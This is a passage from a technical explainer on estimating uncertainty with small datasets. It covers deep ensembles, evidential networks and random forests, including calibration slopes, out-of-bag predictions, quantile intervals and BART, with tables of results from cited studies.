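Testing the whole ensemble requires cases that no member has trained on, which are hard to spare in a small dataset. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which neighbouring members share part of their held-out data. For example, with 200 patients and four networks, 40 of the patients could be divided into four separate groups of ten. Network 1 holds out groups 1 and 2, network 2 holds out groups 2 and 3, network 3 holds out groups 3 and 4, and network 4 holds out groups 4 and 1. Each network trains on 180 patients, and each of the 40 patients can be used to test the average of the two networks that held out that patient's group. If all four networks held out the same patients, training on 180 would leave only 20 for testing.

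An average of two networks is usually more confident than an average of four, so a temperature chosen on averages of two may leave the full ensemble too cautious. In the experiments, the overlapping groups helped mainly when the held-out share was large. A shared validation set of 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best for temperature scaling, but in a dataset of 200 patients, 5% is only ten patients.

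### Five networks and 272 molecules

Ensembles can fail outright when their members do. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (Gruich, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares a baseline of five-network ensembles with a single evidential network on eight molecular datasets. An evidential network outputs a prediction together with estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. Relative error is defined as in the comparison of TabPFN with Gaussian processes, so always predicting the mean scores about 1.

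| Dataset | Training molecules | Relative error, ensemble | Relative error, evidential | Coverage of 90% intervals, ensemble | Coverage of 90% intervals, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPV (solar-cell efficiency) | 272 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 34% | 79% |
| FreeSolv (hydration energy) | 513 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 66% | 73% |
| ESOL (solubility) | 902 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 36% | 81% |
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 1,210 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 48% | 73% |
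| CDK2 (enzyme inhibition) | 1,648 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 59% | 53% |
| Lipophilicity | 3,360 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 66% | 67% |
| hERG (cardiac safety) | 6,690 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 54% | 52% |
| pKa (acidity) | 6,996 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 84% | 41% |

The ensemble was more accurate on five of the eight datasets, but not on the two smallest. With 272 molecules, it did much worse than always predicting the mean. The five networks must have been at least as inaccurate on average, because averaging predictions never gives a larger squared error than the networks' mean squared error. A single network with dropout had a relative error of 0.83 on the same data, so a better training procedure might have avoided the failure. Gruich and colleagues conclude that five networks could not be trained reliably on so few molecules.

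Even on pKa, a larger dataset, one of the five runs failed, with a relative error of 1.21, while the others ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The high coverage on pKa may be a side effect of the failed run, because ensemble members that disagree strongly produce wide intervals.

On every dataset, the ensemble's intervals covered less than the intended 90%. HOPV's test set has only 34 molecules, but chance alone would rarely move coverage by more than about ten points. A more likely cause is that the members trained on squared error and so did not estimate the noise. If the intervals came only from disagreement between members, they left out both the noise and the uncertainty due to the training sample. These results are therefore a warning more about the shortcut that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues advised against than about ensembles whose members learn a noise variance. For interatomic potentials,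 an ensemble of five trained on 1,265 structures did much better.

### Could one larger network do as well?

Five networks have five times as many weights as one, so a single network of the same total size might predict equally well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) raises this question in its title. Whether a single larger network is enough depends on whether the user needs only a good prediction or also a measure of how much the networks disagree.

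If only the prediction matters, one model can sometimes match an ensemble exactly. In the three-weight system, a single model started from zero predicts 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), the same as the average prediction over infinitely many random starts. The formula from He and colleagues implies that a very wide network trained on squared error also ends at the ensemble's average if its starting output is zero everywhere.

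This does not show that widening an ordinary network works as well in practice. Bornschein and colleagues found only that much larger networks did no worse on small datasets, whereas Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble was five percentage points more accurate than its individual networks. But the two studies used different data and networks, and neither compared an ensemble with a single network of the same total size.

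For calibration alone, a single network with a fitted temperature may be enough. On CIFAR-100, it had an ECE of 2.1%, compared with 3.4% for the scaled ensemble. The ensemble had a much better NLL and was also more accurate (78.4% compared with 70.8%), so its main advantage was in telling the classes apart.

One larger network, however, still gives only one prediction for each case, so there is no disagreement to measure. It may be possible to get a spread of predictions without training more networks. A doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), randomly shifts the weights of one trained network along directions that, to a first approximation, leave its training predictions unchanged. The shifts have variance 1 along those directions and 0 along all others, as in the three-weight posterior with τ = 1. The thesis reports state-of-the-art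 calibration for large models, but the scale of 1 is again an assumption that cannot be tested with the training data.

Computing time is a weaker reason to use a single network when the dataset is small. Training all five networks on the 1,265 atomic structures took about ten minutes in total. With 200 patients, the problem is more often having too few held-out cases to check that any of the networks has trained properly.

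## Why do random forests cope with small datasets, and can their probabilities be trusted?

Random forests cope with small datasets because averaging many overfitted trees keeps most of the effects of overfitting close to individual training cases. In simulations with known risks, forests often ranked their training patients perfectly, yet their AUROC on new patients was typically only 0.025 below the best possible. Their probabilities are less dependable. With 200 training patients and nearly fully grown trees, the median calibration slope ranged from 0.45 to 1.52 across tasks, and increasing the training set to 4,000 patients did not reliably bring it closer to the ideal value of 1.

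### Growing a forest

A decision tree splits the training cases into smaller and smaller groups by cutting on one feature at a time, for example at age 60. Its final groups are called leaves. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, describe how a forest turns such trees into probabilities:

1. Draw n cases with replacement from the n training cases. This bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, some of them more than once.
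2. Pick a few features at random, usually the square root of their total number.
3. Among all possible cuts on those features, make the one that best separates events from non-events.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each new group until any further cut would leave a group smaller than a chosen minimum node size.
5. Record the share of events in each leaf.
6. Grow about 500 trees in this way. For a new patient, find the matching leaf in every tree and average the shares.

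The usual score for a cut is the drop in Gini impurity,

p(1 − p) − (n_L/n) × p_L(1 − p_L) − (n_R/n) × p_R(1 − p_R),

where p is the share of events before the cut and p_L and p_R are the shares in the two new groups. Suppose 4 of 10 patients have an event. A cut that leaves 0 of 5 on one side and 4 of 5 on the other scores 0.16, while one that leaves 1 of 5 and 3 of 5 scores only 0.04.

Averaging removes only errors that the trees do not share, and trees grown on the same data with every feature available would be almost identical. Random forests therefore vary the trees by resampling the data and choosing features at random. Adding trees does not cause overfitting, and 250 to 500 are usually enough. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, give the usual node sizes as 1 for classification and 5 for predicting quantities, so the standard classification tree keeps splitting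 until it fits its whole bootstrap sample.

### A weighted average of nearby cases

A forest's prediction for a new input x is a weighted average of the training outcomes,

w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ.

In each tree, the cases that share a leaf with x split a weight of 1 equally, and wᵢ(x) is case i's average weight over all trees. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, use them to measure the effective number of neighbours behind a prediction, which for a single input is

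k = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

If ten cases have a weight of 0.1 each, k is 10.

With a single feature, a fully grown tree predicts the outcome of the nearest case in its bootstrap sample. The nearest training case appears in 63% of the samples, so it gets a weight of 0.63 in the forest's average. The second nearest gets 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23 and the third 0.09, so the effective number of neighbours, k, is about 2.2. One ill patient among many healthy ones therefore raises the predicted risk to 63% where that patient is the nearest case, to 23% where they are the second nearest, and to 9% or less elsewhere.

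Averaging helps more when there are several features. The leaf around an isolated ill patient is then a box, often a long one in the features that the tree did not cut. The boxes differ between trees. Those from trees that used this patient all contain the patient's position but overlap little elsewhere, so the average risk has a narrow spike at that position. Barreñada and colleagues plotted such spikes for real patients and found that they merged into broad areas of high risk where many events lay close together. An isolated spike does little harm because a new patient rarely falls on it.

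Curth and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 500 training cases and five features, using fully grown trees without resampling. At the training inputs, k was always 1. At new inputs, it rose with the number of trees and with the randomness in the choice of features. Adding trees never increased the test error, but too much randomness did. Forests limited to 100 or 200 leaves per tree had almost the same test error as forests with 500 leaves per tree, despite very different training errors.

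The number of neighbours also limits how precise a probability can be. If the true risk near x is ν, noise in the outcomes gives the prediction a standard deviation of roughly

√(ν(1 − ν)/k).

For a risk of 20%, this is 27 percentage points with 2.2 neighbours, 9 with 20 and 4 with 100. The formula is approximate because trees use the outcomes to choose their cuts. Averaging over more neighbours also means including less similar ones. In a dataset of 200 patients, an average over 100 of them will be close to the base rate for almost everyone.

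### Votes and leaf shares

Some forests count votes instead of averaging the class proportions in the leaves. Each tree votes for the more common class in its leaf, and the fraction of trees voting for a class serves as its probability. The table shows the long-run result for a patient with a true risk of 70%, assuming that the leaves of different trees contain independent samples of similar patients.

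| Cases in each leaf | Average of leaf shares | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

A random forest can estimate a class probability by counting the trees' votes or by averaging the class shares in their leaves. The two methods give the same result when each leaf holds a single case. With larger leaves, almost every tree votes for the same class, so that class's share of the votes approaches 1. Increasing the leaf size to get steadier probabilities therefore makes sense only if the software averages class shares.

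Averaging shares does not guarantee good probabilities either. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (Olson and Wyner, 2018) gives an example with 1,000 cases and 50 features, of which only the first matters. The probability of an event is 0.3 when that feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considered 30 random features at each split gave probabilities around 0.3 and 0.7, but one that considered a single random feature gave probabilities close to 0.5. Both forests misclassified 30% of new cases, the lowest rate possible.

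The useful feature is available at 60% of the splits in the first forest and at 2% in the second. With the usual default of seven features, it would be available at 14%. Trees that rarely split on this feature mix cases from both sides in their leaves. If 55% of the weight falls on the correct side, the prediction is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.52. This gives the right class but is far from the correct probability of 0.7. Olson and Wyner used votes but report the same pattern with averaged shares, even with a very large training set.

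### What a perfect training score means

A 2014 simulation study reached a pessimistic conclusion about random forests in medicine. It used three cohorts: 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. The researchers generated outcomes from each of five kinds of model in turn, then trained all five on samples of increasing size. They measured optimism, which is the AUROC on the training data minus the AUROC on validation data.

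Logistic regression reached a stable AUROC with about 20 to 50 events per variable. Forests and neural networks generally needed many more, and their optimism was often above 0.01 even with more than 200. In the cancer data, the forest's optimism fell below 0.01 only when a forest had also generated the outcomes, and then only at 850 events per variable. The researchers advised using such methods only with very large datasets. In the main analysis, however, only the cancer data exceeded 200 events per variable, as the largest training sets for the other two cohorts had about 193 and 61.

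Optimism is also a poor measure of harm. If a model's training AUROC is 1, then

optimism = (1 − best possible AUROC) + (best possible AUROC − test AUROC).

The first term comes from noise in the outcomes, which no amount of data removes, and only the second term is a loss. The 2014 researchers themselves noted that forests and logistic regression had similar AUROCs on the validation data.

Barreñada and colleagues measured the loss directly in simulated patients. They generated the patients in 48 ways, with 4 or 16 predictors, an event rate of 20% and a best possible AUROC of 0.75 or 0.90. They combined these with training sets of 200 or 4,000 patients and minimum node sizes of 2 or 20, giving 192 scenarios. Each scenario had 1,000 training sets and a test set of 100,000 patients.

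The median training AUROC was at least 0.99 in 114 of the 192 scenarios, while the median loss across all scenarios was 0.025 (range 0 to 0.13). Two scenarios with 200 patients, 16 continuous predictors and a node size of 2 both had a training AUROC of 1. In one, the optimism was 0.12, of which 0.10 came from noise and 0.02 was real loss. In the other, the optimism was 0.36, of which 0.25 came from noise and 0.11 was real loss. Training AUROC still gave some indication of the loss, since the median loss was 0.036 in the 114 scenarios and 0.013 in the rest.

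Each training patient helps to grow 63% of the trees. Those trees predict event shares near 1 for patients with an event and near 0 for the others, so the forest ranks the two groups almost perfectly and the training AUROC is very high. The other 37% of trees, grown without that patient, pull the prediction towards the middle. This pushes the training calibration slope above 1, as happened in every scenario, with medians from 1.10 to 19.4. On training data, the forest therefore looks overfitted by AUROC and its predictions look too moderate by slope, but neither result carries over to new patients.

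Three real datasets show that the training score is not very informative. The table gives the chance of picking out the patient of a given type from a group with one patient of each type. Guessing would give 0.20 for the five tumour types, 0.33 for the three brain injury outcomes and 0.25 for the four stroke categories.

| Task | Training patients | Forest, training | Forest, test | Logistic regression, training | Logistic regression, test |
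|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 5,900 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 8,783 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 10,598 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest was better than logistic regression on the first task and worse on the other two, with similar training scores throughout. All the forests had a minimum node size of 2.

### Leaf size and the calibration slope

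Deeper trees have smaller leaves, which separate patients with different risks but make each leaf's share of events a noisier estimate. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives a constructed example in which a tree with no split has an expected Brier score of 0.50 on the original, doubled scale. One split lowers the score to 0.38, and growing the tree fully raises it to 0.75.

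The next table summarises the results of Barreñada and colleagues for training sets of 200 patients. Each row covers 24 ways of generating patients. (The paper's results table appears to swap the labels of the two node sizes, so these figures follow its text.)

| Best possible AUROC | Minimum node size | Median test AUROC | Median test slope | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.45–0.88 |
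| 0.75 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.59–1.33 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 0.73–1.52 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.88 | 1.27 | 0.89–2.34 |

Across all 48 settings, the median slope was 0.81 with a node size of 2 and 1.11 with a node size of 20. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that forests used to estimate probabilities should not have fully grown trees. They mention earlier suggestions to set the node size to 5% or 10% of the sample, which is 10 or 20 for 200 patients. They also consider it natural to tune the node size by negative log-likelihood (NLL) or Brier score.

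Larger leaves help most when outcomes are hard to predict. In 20 of the 24 settings with a best possible AUROC of 0.75, a node size of 20 brought the calibration slope closer to 1, but in 20 of the 24 settings with 0.90, it moved the slope further away. Noise in the predictions lowers the slope, while averaging over dissimilar patients raises it, and larger leaves strengthen the second effect relative to the first. Tuning the node size is therefore safer than using a fixed rule. On the three real datasets, tuning chose node sizes of 8 for ovarian tumours, 261 for brain injury and 591 for stroke.

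More patients do not solve the problem if the leaves stay small. With four uncorrelated continuous predictors of equal strength, a best possible AUROC of 0.75 and a node size of 2, the median calibration slope rose only from 0.48 with 200 patients to 0.66 with 4,000. The standard deviation of a patient's predicted risk across training sets was typically 13 percentage points with 200 patients and 10 with 4,000. The forest still averaged over a few close neighbours, however many patients there were. With 16 such predictors and a best possible AUROC of 0.90, the same increase in patients moved the median slope further from 1 (1.46 to 2.06), while the test AUROC improved from 0.78 to 0.86.

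### Out-of-bag predictions

Each tree leaves out about 37% of the patients in the training data, who are called out-of-bag for that tree. Averaging only the trees that left a patient out gives a prediction made without that patient's outcome. With 500 trees, about 184 contribute to each such prediction. An analyst with 200 patients therefore gets 200 nearly out-of-sample predictions without training another model, and can use them to estimate the calibration slope or fit a correction. The earlier warnings about cross-validation also apply here, including the warning against using the same predictions both to choose the node size and to judge the forest.

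Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an earlier comparison in which correcting a forest's probabilities with out-of-bag predictions generally worked better than setting aside a calibration set. In their own experiments on 30 real datasets, none of the correction methods they tested, including isotonic regression, improved the probabilities consistently. Tuning the forest's settings, or keeping the defaults and growing five times as many trees, often worked as well as the best corrections or better. The main comparison pools datasets that range from small to relatively large, so it doesn't show whether tuning is enough with 200 cases. In simulations with 1,000 cases, default forests gave probabilities that were too extreme when the two classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. Tuning and correction both helped there, but adding trees did not.

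The Laplace correction replaces a leaf's share of s events among m cases with (s + 1)/(m + 2), the posterior mean under a flat prior. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that it significantly improved the NLL and the expected calibration error, contrary to some earlier studies. The correction needs leaves of a reasonable size, though. A leaf with one case can only give 1/3 or 2/3, so a forest made of such leaves could never predict a risk below 1/3.

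### Intervals and predictions beyond the data

Disagreement between trees does not measure epistemic uncertainty. If every tree predicts 0 or 1 and the average is p, the variance of their predictions is always p(1 − p). At a predicted risk of 30%, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points whether the forest was trained on 200 patients or 200,000. An analyst can see how much the predicted risk depends on the sample by resampling the whole dataset many times and growing a complete forest on each version.

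When the outcome is a number, an extension called quantile regression forests uses the weights wᵢ(x) to build a distribution of outcomes. Suppose four training patients have blood pressures of 120, 130, 150 and 160 and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prediction is 133, and the 80% interval runs from the weighted 10th percentile, 120, to the 90th, 150. These intervals show how much the neighbours' outcomes vary, but they don't reflect how few neighbours there are. If k neighbours were equally weighted and comparable with the new patient, the interval from their lowest to their highest outcome would contain the new patient's outcome with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1). That probability is 60% with 4 neighbours and reaches 90% only with 19.

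Another option is to use, say, the 90th percentile of the out-of-bag errors as a margin on either side of each prediction. This resembles split conformal prediction but uses every training case. The exact coverage guarantee does not carry over, because each case helps to grow trees that predict the others.

None of these intervals indicates when a patient is far outside the training data. In each tree, all inputs beyond the outermost cut fall into the same leaf and get the same prediction. With ten training cases where x = 1, 2, …, 10 and y = 2x, a forest of fully grown trees predicts 19.0 at x = 10, slightly below the true 20 because some bootstrap samples miss the last case. It also predicts 19.0 at x = 20, where the true value is 40, and at x = 1,000. Since the weights are never negative and add up to 1, no forest can predict a value above the highest training outcome or below the lowest.

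Beyond the edge of its training data, a random forest predicts the same risk as it does at the edge. Its probabilities are therefore less extreme there than those of a ReLU network, but its uncertainty does not increase as a Gaussian process's does.

### How many cases does a forest need?

Rules based on events per variable were made for regression, and recent work uses simulation instead. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria. A mean-based criterion requires models to perform well enough on average, while an assurance criterion requires, say, 80% of models to perform well enough. The assurance criterion usually requires more data, especially for methods whose fit changes a lot from one sample to the next. Their software, pmsims, trains the chosen method on simulated samples of different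 sizes and uses the resulting learning curve to find the required sample size. They found that this size varied substantially with the modelling method and the performance measure.

Such calculations assume that performance improves with sample size, but a forest's calibration may not. In the setting above with four uncorrelated predictors, a node size of 20 and 4,000 patients, the middle half of the calibration slopes lay between about 0.74 and 0.78. A target slope of 0.9 cannot be met at that sample size under either criterion, and the results from small samples do not show that a larger one would meet it. A simulation for a forest should therefore vary the node size with the sample size and include any tuning or correction the analyst plans to use.

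### A prior on a sum of trees

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) model the outcome as a sum of many small trees, usually 200, plus noise, and place a prior on the trees. Under the usual prior, a group at depth d splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)², which is 95% at the top, 24% one level down and 11% at the next. Most trees therefore have only two or three leaves. A second prior keeps each leaf's contribution close to zero, so that no single tree dominates and the sum stays roughly within the range of the observed outcomes. A Monte Carlo sampler repeatedly proposes changes to one tree at a time and keeps or rejects them according to the posterior. Each draw is a complete sum of trees, so the spread of the draws estimates epistemic uncertainty, unlike the disagreement between a random forest's trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model converts the sum into a probability. With few cases,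 the intervals depend heavily on these priors, whose scale the software often sets from the same data. The sampler can also get stuck among similar trees. Beyond the range of the data, each tree's prediction is still constant, so BART's intervals may widen too little there.
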